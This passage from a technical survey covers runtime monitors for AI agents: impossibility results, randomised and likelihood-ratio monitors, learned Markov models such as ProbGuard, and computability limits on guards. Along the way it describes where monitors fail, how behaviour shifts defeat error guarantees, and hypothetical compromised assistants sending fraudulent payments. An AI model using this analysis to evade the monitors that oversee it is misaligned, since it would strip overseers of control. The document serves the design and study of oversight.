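A margin of error does not change the result. Aceto and colleagues relax soundness by letting a monitor accept with up to c times the probability that P holds, for some c above 1. If a monitor accepts a trajectory t that violates P, it accepts with probability 1 on the chain that emits only t, where the limit is c × 0 = 0. They also relax completeness, so that a monitor must accept with at least d times the probability that P holds, for some d between 0 and 1. If a monitor never accepts a trajectory t that satisfies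 P, it accepts with probability 0 on the chain that emits only t, which is below the required d × 1. An additive margin does not change the result either. Suppose the probability of acceptance may exceed the probability of P by 0.05. For an unsound monitor, it exceeds it by 1 on the chain that emits only the wrongly accepted trajectory.

One could condition on the verdict and require, for example, that P hold in at least 95% of the runs the monitor accepts, but on the one-trajectory chain P holds in none of them. One could also require the monitor to accept at least 95% of the runs that satisfy P, but on the chain for a missed trajectory it accepts none. All these relaxations allow only a small share of errors, and on these chains the monitor's verdict is wrong on every run.

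### What the proof depends on

The guarantee has to hold for every possible chain, including chains with no randomness. An assistant would behave almost like one of these if its software always chose the language model's most probable output and its environment always responded in the same way. But most assistants sample their outputs, which raises the question of whether the theorem still holds if chains without randomness are excluded.

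The problem remains even if every event must have some chance of occurring at every step. A chain could emit the next event of t with probability 1 − 0.01/2 at the first step, 1 − 0.01/4 at the second, 1 − 0.01/8 at the third, and so on, and share the remaining probability among the other events. It would then emit the whole of t with probability at least 0.99. If the monitor wrongly accepts t, it accepts with probability at least 0.99 on this chain, although P holds with probability at most 0.01.

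A fixed minimum probability does change the result. Suppose the monitor's designer knows that, whatever has happened before, the assistant checks its inbox with probability at least 0.001 at each step. Then the assistant checks its inbox infinitely often with probability 1, so a monitor that outputs "satisfied" before the first event is correct with probability 1. The monitor uses no observations to reach this verdict, so the verdict is only as reliable as the designer's assumption, which is false if the assistant can crash.

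The theorem therefore shows how much a monitor loses by knowing nothing about the system, and it doesn't count against monitors that know something. Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitors need more power to cover more properties, and they suggest randomisation or information about the system. The information can be quite limited. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) uses visible states and a lower bound on transition probabilities, while *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) uses visible states and the ability to restart the system. Repeated runs also let a monitor estimate how often a property holds. *If At First You Don’t Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) shows that they extend monitoring to some properties about what a system could do, which no single run can settle.

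### Monitors that toss coins

Randomising the monitor requires neither knowledge of the system nor a second run. Sistla and Srinivas began the study of randomised monitors for formally specified properties in 2008, and Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, worked out what such monitors can do with finite memory. Their monitor is a finite automaton that picks its next state at random, with probabilities set by its current state and the event it has just read. It raises an alarm when it enters its reject state, which it can never leave. It has no "satisfied" output.

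The trajectory is now fixed, and the probabilities come from the monitor's coin tosses. Since alarms are permanent, the chance of an alarm within the first n events never decreases as n grows. The chance of an alarm on the whole trajectory is the limit of these values.

For example, the property "the assistant eventually sends its report" has no bad prefixes, so a sound deterministic monitor can never detect a violation. A randomised monitor needs three states, "waiting", "done" and "alarm". While it is waiting, each event other than the report moves it to "alarm" with probability 1%. The report moves it to "done", where it stays.

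If the report never comes, the chance of no alarm after n events is 0.99 to the power n. This approaches zero, so an alarm is certain to come eventually, on average after 100 events. The monitor can also raise false alarms. The chance of one is about 10% if ten other events precede the report and 63% if 100 do, and it stays below 100% however late the report is. An award abstract from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls this "graceful degradation", because the monitor becomes more likely to reject the longer a requirement stays unmet. A monitor with a fixed deadline of 100 steps would instead raise no false alarms for reports that arrive in time and one for every later report.

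Chadha and colleagues generalise this construction. They start from a deterministic Büchi automaton for the violations, which visits marked states infinitely often exactly when the trajectory violates the property. The monitor follows this automaton and tosses a coin at each visit to a marked state, raising an alarm on heads. A violating trajectory leads to infinitely many tosses, so the monitor raises an alarm with probability 1, while an acceptable trajectory leads to only finitely many and has some chance of passing.

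For regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can describe, this construction works exactly when the property is an "almost safety" property, meaning a union of countably many safety properties. For example, "eventually sends its report" is the union of "sends its report within n steps" over all n, and "eventually stops retrying a failed payment" is the union of "no retries after step n" over all n.

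### One-sided and two-sided error

Chadha and colleagues define four classes of properties by how likely the monitor is to raise an alarm. In the table, x is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1.

| Class | Alarm chance on acceptable runs | Alarm chance on violations | Properties in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong acceptance | 0 | Above 0 | Exactly the regular safety properties |
| Weak acceptance | Below 1 | 1 | All regular almost safety properties and some non-regular ones |
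| Non-strict cut-point | At most x | Above x | All regular safety properties and some non-regular ones |
| Strict cut-point | Below x | At least x | The whole weak-acceptance class and more, but only almost safety properties |

Strong and weak acceptance allow one-sided error. Under strong acceptance, the monitor raises no false alarms but may miss violations, and randomness makes no additional properties monitorable. A deterministic monitor can track every state the randomised one might be in and raise an alarm as soon as the reject state is among them. It catches every violation, and it raises no false alarms because the randomised monitor has no chance of reaching the reject state on acceptable runs.

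The report example belongs to the weak acceptance class, in which the monitor never misses a violation but may raise false alarms. According to Chadha and colleagues, Sistla and Srinivas showed that with unlimited memory, this class contains exactly the almost safety properties.

Even with finite memory, randomized monitors can capture properties that no finite automaton can describe. One of the three-state monitors in the paper could watch an assistant that retries a failed payment. It starts in a state "early", and each step without a retry moves it to "ready" with probability 1/2. A retry raises an alarm in "early" and sends the monitor back to "early" from "ready". After a pause of n steps, a retry therefore passes with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the pauses last 1, 2, 3 steps and so on, the product of these probabilities stays above zero, and the monitor has about a 29% chance of never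 raising an alarm. If every pause lasts ten steps, the product falls to zero and an alarm is certain, although it takes about 1,000 retries on average. The monitor can therefore permit endless retries only if the pauses grow fast enough.

Under weak acceptance, no monitor works for "the assistant checks the inbox infinitely often", even with unlimited memory. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm with probability 1 on every run with finitely many checks. Consider a run in which the assistant idles until the probability that an alarm has been raised reaches 1/2, checks once, idles until it reaches 3/4, checks again, and so on. Each wait is finite, because idling forever would bring the probability to 1. This run is acceptable because it contains infinitely many checks, yet the monitor raises an alarm on it with probability 1. The same argument applies to "every payment is eventually confirmed",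 with each check replaced by a confirmation and a new payment.

A monitor with a permanent "satisfied" state can instead handle both properties by recognising runs that satisfy them. For inbox checks, it tosses a coin at each check and outputs "satisfied" on heads. It is certain to recognise every satisfying run eventually, but it may also output "satisfied" on a run in which the checks later stop.

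### Bounding both kinds of error

The two cut-point classes allow errors on both sides. The choice of x doesn't affect which properties belong to them, because scaling a monitor's alarm probabilities adapts it to a different x. A three-state monitor shows how fine a distinction these classes allow. Suppose there are two events, 0 and 1, and the monitor tosses a fair coin at each event until the first heads. At that point it raises an alarm if the current event is 1 and stops watching if it is 0. The chance of an alarm is 1/2 if the first event is 1, plus 1/4 if the second is 1, and so on. This sum is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the events. With a cut-point of x, the monitor therefore permits exactly the trajectories whose number is at most x. If x is irrational, no finite automaton can describe this set.

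Such a distinction is of little practical use. Trajectories with alarm chances of 0.4999 and 0.5001 fall on different sides of 0.5, but a user sees only whether there was an alarm. A monitor with a cut-point can also be hard to check. Chadha and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether such a monitor permits any trajectory. For the one-sided classes, a program can decide this with memory polynomial in the size of the monitor.

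A useful error guarantee requires a gap between alarm chances, such as at most 5% on acceptable trajectories and at least 95% on violations. Chadha and colleagues prove that a finite-state monitor with any such gap, however small, can cover only regular safety properties. The argument that the property must be a safety property also works for monitors with unlimited memory. A violation's alarm chance is the limit of the chances on its finite prefixes, so if it is at least 95%, some prefix already has a chance above 5%. Continuing that prefix cannot lower the chance, so no continuation is acceptable. Every violation therefore has such a prefix, which makes the property a safety property.

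The report example shows why choosing the alarm probabilities differently cannot avoid this. Suppose a designer varies the alarm probability from step to step so that the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however late the report arrives. Until the report arrives, the monitor sees the same events as on a run with no report. On a run with no report, the chance of an alarm by any given step is therefore also at most 5%. This bound holds at every step, so the monitor would miss at least 95% of the runs in which the assistant never reports.

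The same limit applies when the system is also random. If the monitor's random choices are independent of the system, a bound on false alarms for every acceptable trajectory also holds on average over the acceptable runs of any Markov chain. Conversely, a bound that holds for every Markov chain must hold for each acceptable trajectory, because some chain produces only that trajectory. The same argument applies to missed violations. Without knowledge of the system, a randomized monitor that keeps both error rates low can therefore detect violations only of safety properties.

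## What can a monitor decide when it has a probabilistic model of the agent?

With a probabilistic model, a monitor has to consider only one chain instead of every possible chain. If correct and faulty runs of that chain look different enough, the monitor can judge even a property such as "the assistant checks the inbox infinitely often" with as small a chance of error as its designer wants.

### Monitorability of a known chain

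A hidden Markov chain moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits an observable symbol at each step. Sistla, Zefran and Feng defined monitorability for such chains in *Monitorability of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2011). A property is monitorable on a known chain if, for every error level ε above zero, some monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε on runs that violate the property and at most ε on runs that satisfy it. Different values of ε may need different monitors.

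Suppose the assistant has three hidden states. It starts in "trial", where it checks the inbox with probability 0.1 at each step. Before each step, it moves from "trial" to "stable" with probability 0.01 and to "stuck" with probability 0.01, and it never leaves either state. In "stable" it keeps checking at the same rate, and in "stuck" it only idles. Half of all runs end up in "stable" and contain infinitely many checks, while the rest end up in "stuck" and violate the property.

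One monitor waits until step 1,000 and raises an alarm if the last 100 steps contain no check. A correct run triggers this alarm with probability 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.003%. The monitor can miss a faulty run only if the assistant was still in "trial" at step 900, which has a chance of about 1 in 80 million. Waiting longer and looking at a longer stretch can make both error rates arbitrarily small, so the property is monitorable on this chain, even though every prefix is ugly without the model.

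Any property that a finite automaton can describe reduces to this form. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) start from the chain combined with a deterministic automaton for the property, so each state records the position in both. With probability 1, a finite chain eventually enters a group of states it cannot leave, then visits every state in that group infinitely often. Whether the run satisfies the property depends only on which group it enters, so each group is either good or bad. In the example, the two groups are "stable" and "stuck".

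### Total variation distance

Monitoring now amounts to telling two chains apart, one that behaves like the faulty runs and one that behaves like the correct runs. Let h be the probability of ending in a bad group from a given state. Each transition probability in the faulty chain is the original probability multiplied by h at the destination state and divided by h at the starting state. For the assistant, h is 1/2 in "trial", 1 in "stuck" and 0 in "stable". The faulty chain therefore moves from "trial" to "stuck" with probability 0.01 × 1/(1/2) = 0.02 and never moves to "stable". The correct chain moves from "trial" to "stable" with probability 0.02 and never moves to "stuck".

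The total variation distance between two chains is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of observation sequences. It limits every monitor. If the distance is d, the probability of an alarm can be at most d higher on faulty runs than on correct ones, because "the monitor raises an alarm" is one such set. The miss rate is 1 minus the alarm probability on faulty runs, so

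false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d.

Kiefer and Sistla proved that a property is monitorable on a chain exactly when this distance is 1. If the distance is smaller, the inequality prevents the two error probabilities from both being very small. If it is 1, some set of infinite observation sequences has probability 1 under the faulty chain and 0 under the correct one. A monitor cannot check directly whether a sequence is in this set, but it can approximate the set with finite prefixes. For every ε > 0, there are a length k and a set of length-k prefixes with probability at least 1 − ε under the faulty chain and at most ε under the correct one. The monitor reads k events and raises an alarm if the prefix is in the set.

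In one example, the share of the symbol *a* tends to 5/7 under one chain and to a different value under the other. A finite prefix doesn't determine the limit, but the share of *a* in a long prefix is usually close to it. Counting symbols is not always enough to tell two chains apart, because both can emit each symbol with the same frequency and differ only in the order.

An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the distance is 1 by solving one linear program for each state of the first chain. This result corrected an error in the 2011 paper, which had claimed that monitorability is undecidable for finite systems. The algorithm determines only whether a monitor exists, so Kiefer and Sistla needed a separate construction to produce one.

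Sistla and colleagues also defined strong monitorability, which requires a single monitor with both error rates equal to zero. The inbox property is not strongly monitorable on the example chain because a stable assistant can idle for any finite number of steps. Checking strong monitorability is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder than checking monitorability. To have a zero false-alarm rate, a monitor may raise an alarm only at a prefix that no correct run can produce. Recognising such prefixes requires tracking the set of hidden states that are still possible, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states.

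### One different call, or many

Suppose that a healthy assistant starts each run with tool A with probability 0.9 and with tool B otherwise, while a faulty one starts with A with probability 0.6. After the first call they behave identically, whichever tool they used. The distance is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the two error rates of any monitor add up to at least 0.7. A monitor that raises an alarm on B reaches this limit, with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 60% miss rate. One that never raises an alarm has rates of 0% and 100%, which add up to 1. Watching the run for longer doesn't help, because the later events contain no further evidence. An observer of many independent runs could tell the two assistants apart by counting how often each starts with A, but a monitor of a single run observes only one first call.

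Now suppose the same difference occurs at every call, independently of earlier calls. Each B multiplies the likelihood ratio of "faulty" to "healthy" by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each A multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. A monitor that reads a fixed number of calls and then chooses the more probable hypothesis has the smallest possible sum of error rates for that number.

| Calls read | Raises an alarm if B occurs at least | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
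|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 3 times | 7% | 17% |
| 50 | 12 times | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 23 times | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The distance over the whole run is 1, because the share of B calls tends to 10% in one case and 40% in the other. Kiefer and Sistla show that for any two chains at distance 1, the error of such a fixed-length monitor falls exponentially with the number of events. The method also works for more than two chains, so a monitor can identify which of several known faults has occurred if every pair of chains is at distance 1.

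### A likelihood-ratio monitor

Kiefer and Sistla's second monitor has no fixed observation length, which makes it more convenient for an always-on assistant that may develop a fault early or late. At regular intervals, it computes the likelihood ratio of the faulty chain to the correct chain. It raises an alarm if the ratio has reached 1/ε and otherwise continues monitoring.

For each hidden state of each chain, the monitor stores the probability that the chain emits the events seen so far and ends in that state, so it doesn't have to store the prefix itself. When a new event arrives, the monitor updates these values using the chain's transition probabilities, then sets to zero the value of every state that emits a different event. The sum over a chain's states is the probability that the chain emits the prefix.

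On correct runs, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most ε. The proof considers all prefixes at which it would raise its first alarm:

1. The likelihood ratio at each of these prefixes is at least 1/ε, so the correct chain gives the prefix at most ε times the probability that the faulty chain gives it.
2. No run contains two of these prefixes, because a run has only one first alarm. Their probabilities under the faulty chain therefore add up to at most 1.
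3. Their probabilities under the correct chain add up to at most ε.

The bound holds over the whole infinite run, no matter how often the monitor checks the ratio, so the ratio is a simple example of an e-process.

This half of the guarantee holds for any two chains, but detection depends on the distance between them. If that distance is 1, the ratio reaches every threshold with probability 1 on faulty runs, so the monitor misses none. In the example with one different call, the ratio is 4 after a B and stays there. A monitor with ε = 1% raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 100, so it never raises one in this example.

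When there is a difference at every call, a faulty assistant raises the logarithm of the ratio by an average of 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3), or about 0.31, per call. Reaching ln 100 (about 4.6) takes between 15 and 19 calls on average. For ε = 0.01%, it takes between 30 and 34. Each tenfold reduction in the false-alarm rate therefore adds only seven or eight calls.

Kiefer and Sistla prove this logarithmic growth for all chains at distance 1. Their bound on the expected number of events before an alarm on a faulty run is

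(36m/c²) × ln(1/ε) + (147m/c²) × ε + m,

where m is the total number of states in both chains, and c is a lower bound on how much the chains' predictions for the next m events differ at every point they can reach. The bound is loose. For the two assistants it gives thousands of calls instead of fewer than 20. It has to cover chains in which evidence arrives very unevenly. In one of their examples, ten *a*s followed by a *b* change the ratio by a factor of more than 57 at the last event, and longer stretches of *a* produce even larger jumps. The dependence on c can matter more in practice than the dependence on ε, because halving c makes the bound about four times as long.

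In the inbox example, a rule such as "raise an alarm after 80 idle steps" would eventually raise a false alarm, since a stable assistant that runs forever will sooner or later idle for 80 steps. A monitor that uses the likelihood ratio instead requires more idle steps the later the last check came. Each step before that check is evidence against the faulty chain, which would have had a 2% chance of getting stuck at that step. With ε = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm after about 80 idle steps if the last check came at step 100, and after about 250 if it came at step 1,000. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1%, even on an endless run.

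### Estimating the present risk

An operator may want to know whether the agent is in a dangerous state now, or how likely it is to reach one within the next few steps, rather than get a verdict on the whole run. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) illustrates the first question with a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor detects a dry road but can't distinguish ice from being off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10, and after "dry, icy, icy" it is 13/22, or about 59%. Computing this probability for a given sequence is easy, but checking that a finite automaton raises an alarm on exactly the sequences above a risk threshold, up to some maximum length, is coNP-complete. That makes it at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

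These calculations need a probability for every event, including the arrival of a malicious email. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) remove this requirement in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process contains choices without probabilities, and a scheduler is any rule for making them. The monitor computes the risk of the current state given the observations and takes the highest value over all schedulers.

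Suppose an attacker may or may not send the assistant a malicious email, and the monitor can't see whether it was sent. The email compromises the assistant with probability 0.03. A compromised assistant then writes to an unfamiliar address with probability 0.5, and an uncompromised one does so with probability 0.01. The monitor sees the assistant write to an unfamiliar address. If the attacker sent the email, the probability that the assistant is compromised is 0.03 × 0.5/(0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.01), or about 61%. If the attacker didn't send it, the probability is zero. The monitor reports the higher value, 61%, so it doesn't have to assume how often attackers send such emails.

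The calculation is harder when the model combines choices with probabilities, because the monitor has to track a set of distributions over states. With choices alone it tracks a set of possible states, and with probabilities alone it tracks one distribution. Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor needs 2ⁿ distributions, so 41 states can require about a million. Leaving out any of them can make the monitor underestimate a later risk. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, because the next observation may be possible only from a state the monitor has discarded.

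Their alternative takes polynomial time. It copies the model once for each observed event and sends every path inconsistent with the observations back to the start. Among the paths that are never sent back, each state has the same probability as in the original model given the observations. Linear programming finds the scheduler with the highest risk. However, memory use grows with the length of the prefix, which is acceptable for an aircraft's landing approach but awkward for an assistant that runs for months.

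### Unknown finite chains

Esparza and colleagues assume much less, requiring only that the system is some finite Markov chain in which the property has a positive probability. The monitor can observe the chain's states and restart the chain at any time. It keeps restarting until the system is on a run that satisfies the property, rather than classifying a given run. With probability 1, it restarts only finitely often and the last run satisfies the property. This works for every property that a finite automaton can describe, including that an event happens infinitely often.

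The monitor keeps a graph of the states and transitions seen so far in the run. It uses this graph to find the set of states the run would stay in if it only repeated transitions it has already made. For inbox checks, this set is bad if it contains no check. The simplest version, the cautious monitor, restarts the run as soon as it finds a bad set. A violating run triggers a restart with probability 1, and some satisfying runs never trigger one.

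The cautious monitor can be extremely slow. Suppose the assistant has to pass through n idle states before its first check, and at each one it stays for another step with probability 1/2. The monitor treats a single repetition as a bad set and restarts, so the assistant reaches the check only if it repeats no state, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The bold monitor waits for more repetitions before it restarts, and the number it requires grows with each new set it finds. If the property has probability p and the monitor is given a lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities, the expected number of restarts is at most 1/(p(1 − ε)), where ε is the share of satisfying runs it may wrongly abort. On a model of the Bluetooth protocol with p = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 10, and the monitor restarted 6.6 times on average over five trials. A variant needs no bound on transition probabilities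 but takes longer.

*Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) showed that the monitor doesn't have to see the states either. For "infinitely many inbox checks", the paper's strategy runs the system in blocks of 2n steps after the n-th restart. At the end of each block, it restarts the system if the second half of the current run contains no check. After the fourth restart, for example, it looks at the last 4 steps when the run reaches step 8, the last 8 at step 16, and the last 12 at step 24. It tolerates longer stretches without checks as the run gets longer, much as the likelihood-ratio monitor does.

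Neither method gives a verdict, because the monitor can never determine that a restart was the last one. Esparza and Grande suggest stopping after a fixed time and treating a run as a candidate if it has gone a long time without a restart. Both methods suit testing better than live supervision, since restarting the assistant does not recover money it has already sent.

### Models learned from agents' runs

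No one supplies a Markov chain with a language-model agent, so several recent systems estimate one from recorded behaviour. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a paper since revised, describe a monitor that tries to give a warning before a violation. It works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no features of the situation and defines which combinations are unsafe. For a household robot these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "it has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
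2. ProbGuard counts the transitions between abstract states in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that an unobserved transition does not get probability zero.
3. While the agent runs, a model checker computes the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state from the current one.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

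With θ = 0.9, for instance, ProbGuard issues a warning if it predicts a 0.86 probability of staying safe. For rules with deadlines, it adds a countdown to the abstract state, as in the monitor for "confirmed within ten steps".

The first experiments used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning first. At θ = 0.3, the warning came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios it came less than a second ahead. There were no false alarms at this threshold. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

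The second set of experiments used a simulated household agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the other 59.38% completed the task. The last two columns of the table compare each setting with these figures.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
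| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn in prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The last two columns for the "stop" settings approximate detection and false-alarm rates, if stopping a run that would have been completed counts as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1 at the strictest setting and about 1.6 at the best. The sum of the error rates is lowest at θ = 0.7, where it is about 0.79, compared with 0.7 in the example with one different call. Weak separation is not surprising, because the monitor has to raise these alarms before the violation, when there may be little evidence of it. Adding a warning to the prompt gave a better trade-off than stopping the run, because the agent could change its plan and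 still finish the task.

The probabilities behind these alarms also rest on little data, since Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. According to their analysis, estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent under a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. If a dangerous sequence occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 21% chance that it appears in none of the 30. The added counts keep its estimated probability above zero but don't show how often it actually occurs.

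*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a Markov decision process and updates it while the agent works. In this model, tool calls are choices and their results are random. The system repeatedly computes quantities such as the highest possible probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps to completion. The prototype monitors RepairAgent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. A developer defines states such as "collecting information" or "trying a fix" by hand. The paper shows that the parts work together but reports no error rates.

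The highest probability of success assumes that the agent makes the best choice in every state. A low value is therefore a useful warning, because even the best choices would probably fail, but a high value doesn't predict success, since the agent may choose badly. To be cautious about the risk of a harmful action, a monitor can use the highest probability of harm over all choices, as Junges and colleagues do.

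### Does a finite, stationary chain fit an agent?

A language model with fixed sampling settings has finitely many states in a narrow sense, because the probabilities of its next output depend only on the text in its context window, and only finitely many texts fit. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow about 10^500,000 texts, and files, mailboxes and bank accounts add further states. The context also grows with each call, as in Codex. The full state therefore rarely recurs, so a monitor can't count repeated transitions or wait for the agent to revisit a state.

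Abstraction makes states recur but can discard history that affects the risk. Suppose that 2% of runs contain a malicious email and that half of these runs end in a fraudulent payment. If the abstract state records only "about to pay", the learned chain gives every payment the same risk, about 1% if each run has one payment. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would never give a warning, even though the true risk is 50% after a malicious email and zero otherwise. Adding the feature "has read mail from a stranger" would help, but someone would have to think of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers errors from limited data but not from a poor choice of features.

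If an always-on assistant is modeled as a finite Markov chain that can reach an unsafe state from every other state, it will eventually reach one with probability 1. The predicted probability of staying safe forever is then zero from the first step, so the monitor raises an alarm immediately, whatever the threshold. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step leaves only a 37% chance of 10,000 safe steps. The monitor should instead predict the probability of a violation within a time limit, such as the next 50 steps. ProbGuard's household tasks avoid this problem because they end.

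The transition probabilities may also change when a provider updates the language model, a user connects a new tool, or an attacker adapts to the assistant's habits. Koohestani gives this as a reason to keep learning the probabilistic model during operation, since interaction with the real world may invalidate a result proved before deployment. But if the assistant slowly begins to misuse a tool, the updated chain will treat the misuse as normal unless the definition of an unsafe state covers it. The monitor's own warnings also change the agent's behavior. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs recorded before deployment, so after it adds a warning to the prompt, its predictions still describe an agent that has not received one.

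A moderate change in an agent's behavior can undo an error guarantee. The likelihood-ratio monitor with ε = 1% uses a model in which tool B makes up 10% of a healthy assistant's calls and 40% of a faulty one's. If a harmless update raises the healthy share to 20%, the chance of a false alarm over an endless run rises from 1% to roughly 40%. If the share rises to 25%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average even though nothing is wrong, and a false alarm is eventually certain.

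One remedy is to give each transition a range of probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn these ranges from simulated runs, and their monitor reports the highest risk under any chain within them. If the true chain lies within the ranges, this figure is never lower than the risk calculated from the same observations using the true chain. The designer must still know the states and possible transitions in advance.

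Detection is slower when the monitor allows for uncertainty about healthy behaviour. If the healthy share of B calls may be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the likelihood-ratio monitor can compare "faulty" with the least favourable value, 20%. Each B then doubles the ratio, and each A multiplies it by 0.75. The 1% limit on false alarms holds for every share in the range, but detecting the faulty assistant takes between 44 and 51 calls on average instead of 15 to 19. If the range extends to 40%, healthy and faulty behaviour overlap, and the ratio stays at 1.

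## Can a program always tell whether a prefix is bad?

Every monitor described so far relies on a test that a program can run after each event, such as looking up a state in a table or updating a likelihood ratio. Some safety properties have no such test. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix by definition, but there may be no program that can tell the bad prefixes from the others.

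Most safety properties have no program that recognises their bad prefixes, because there are more safety properties than programs. Roşu showed in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. Each program is a finite text, so there are only as many programs as whole numbers, which is a smaller infinity.

Roşu also proved that for any set S of whole numbers, there is a safety property that is as hard to monitor as membership in S is to decide. For example, suppose the assistant must not send its first email after exactly n inbox checks if n is in S. Then n checks followed by an email form a bad prefix exactly when n is in S, so a monitor that recognises these prefixes can also decide which numbers belong to S.

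### Decidable sets and the halting problem

A set is decidable if some program, given any item, always stops and correctly answers whether the item belongs to the set. The best-known undecidable set consists of the programs that eventually halt. Turing's proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program H can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input.
2. Write a program G that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H answers yes, G loops forever. If H answers no, G halts.
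3. Run G on its own text. If H answers that G halts, G loops forever. If H answers that G never halts, G halts. H is wrong either way.

Anyone can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. A set is semi-decidable if some program can confirm every member in finite time, even if it runs forever on some non-members. The set of programs that never halt is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could check any program for halting and for never halting side by side, and one of the two checks would always finish, which would solve the halting problem.

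The difference affects what a monitor can do. Suppose the assistant sometimes emails programs to people. Two rules, adapted from a pair in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020), are "never email a program that halts" and "email only programs that halt". Both are safety properties, because any violation is complete as soon as the assistant sends the email.

For the first rule, the bad prefixes are semi-decidable. After the n-th event, a monitor can run every program emailed so far for n steps and output "violated" if one of them halts. On an infinite run, it eventually detects every violation, but possibly long after the email was sent. To stop a forbidden email without holding up permitted ones, the monitor would have to decide whether the prefix is bad before the email is sent, which requires the set of bad prefixes to be decidable.

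For the second rule, no program can confirm every bad prefix, so even a late alarm is impossible for some violations. A monitor could stop every violation by holding each email until the attached program halts, but at each violation it would wait forever without reaching a verdict.

### Exact monitors

In 2000, Schneider described which security policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program and intervening before a violation. Viswanathan added the condition that the monitor's test be computable, meaning that a program can decide whether any given finite prefix passes.

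Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* why this condition is necessary. In their model, the first event of every run contains the running program's text. A test that did not have to be computable could read this text and immediately reject any program that will never halt. "The program eventually halts" would then count as enforceable, although it is a liveness property that no real monitor can enforce.

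*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) turns the condition into an exact boundary. It starts from a set of forbidden finite trajectories, where every extension of a forbidden trajectory is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor either allows it or stops the run.

- A monitor is sound if it stops every run that is about to become forbidden.
- It is permissive if it never stops a permitted run.
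- It is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

Their theorem states that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden trajectories is decidable. If the set is decidable, a program that decides it can run before each action and serve as the monitor. Conversely, if an exact monitor exists, a program can decide whether a trajectory is forbidden by running the monitor on each of its prefixes. The trajectory is permitted if the monitor lets every prefix through, and forbidden otherwise.

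If the set is undecidable, every sound monitor stops infinitely many permitted trajectories, and every permissive monitor lets infinitely many forbidden ones through. If a monitor made only finitely many errors, a program could decide the set by running the monitor and correcting its answers on a list of those errors.

### Reading a program and watching it run

Agents often write scripts and then run them. Amer and colleagues use the term "guard" for something that examines an output, such as a script, before anyone uses it. The same boundary applies to guards if the language model can produce every possible string. In that case, a guard can be exact only if some program decides which outputs are forbidden, and that program can serve as the guard.

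Rice's theorem makes this condition hard to meet. Amer and colleagues prove a version of it for policies that depend only on the actions a program performs. Any such policy that permits some programs and forbids others is undecidable. For example, suppose a policy forbids scripts that ever delete an email. Given any program p, one can write a script that first runs p internally, without any visible action, and then deletes an email. The script violates the policy exactly when p halts, so a guard that classified all such scripts correctly would solve the halting problem.

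Randomness does not help the guard. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, any guard that tosses coins and always halts has at least a 50% chance of error on some output. Also, if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no program can decide, for every guard, whether that guard is sound.

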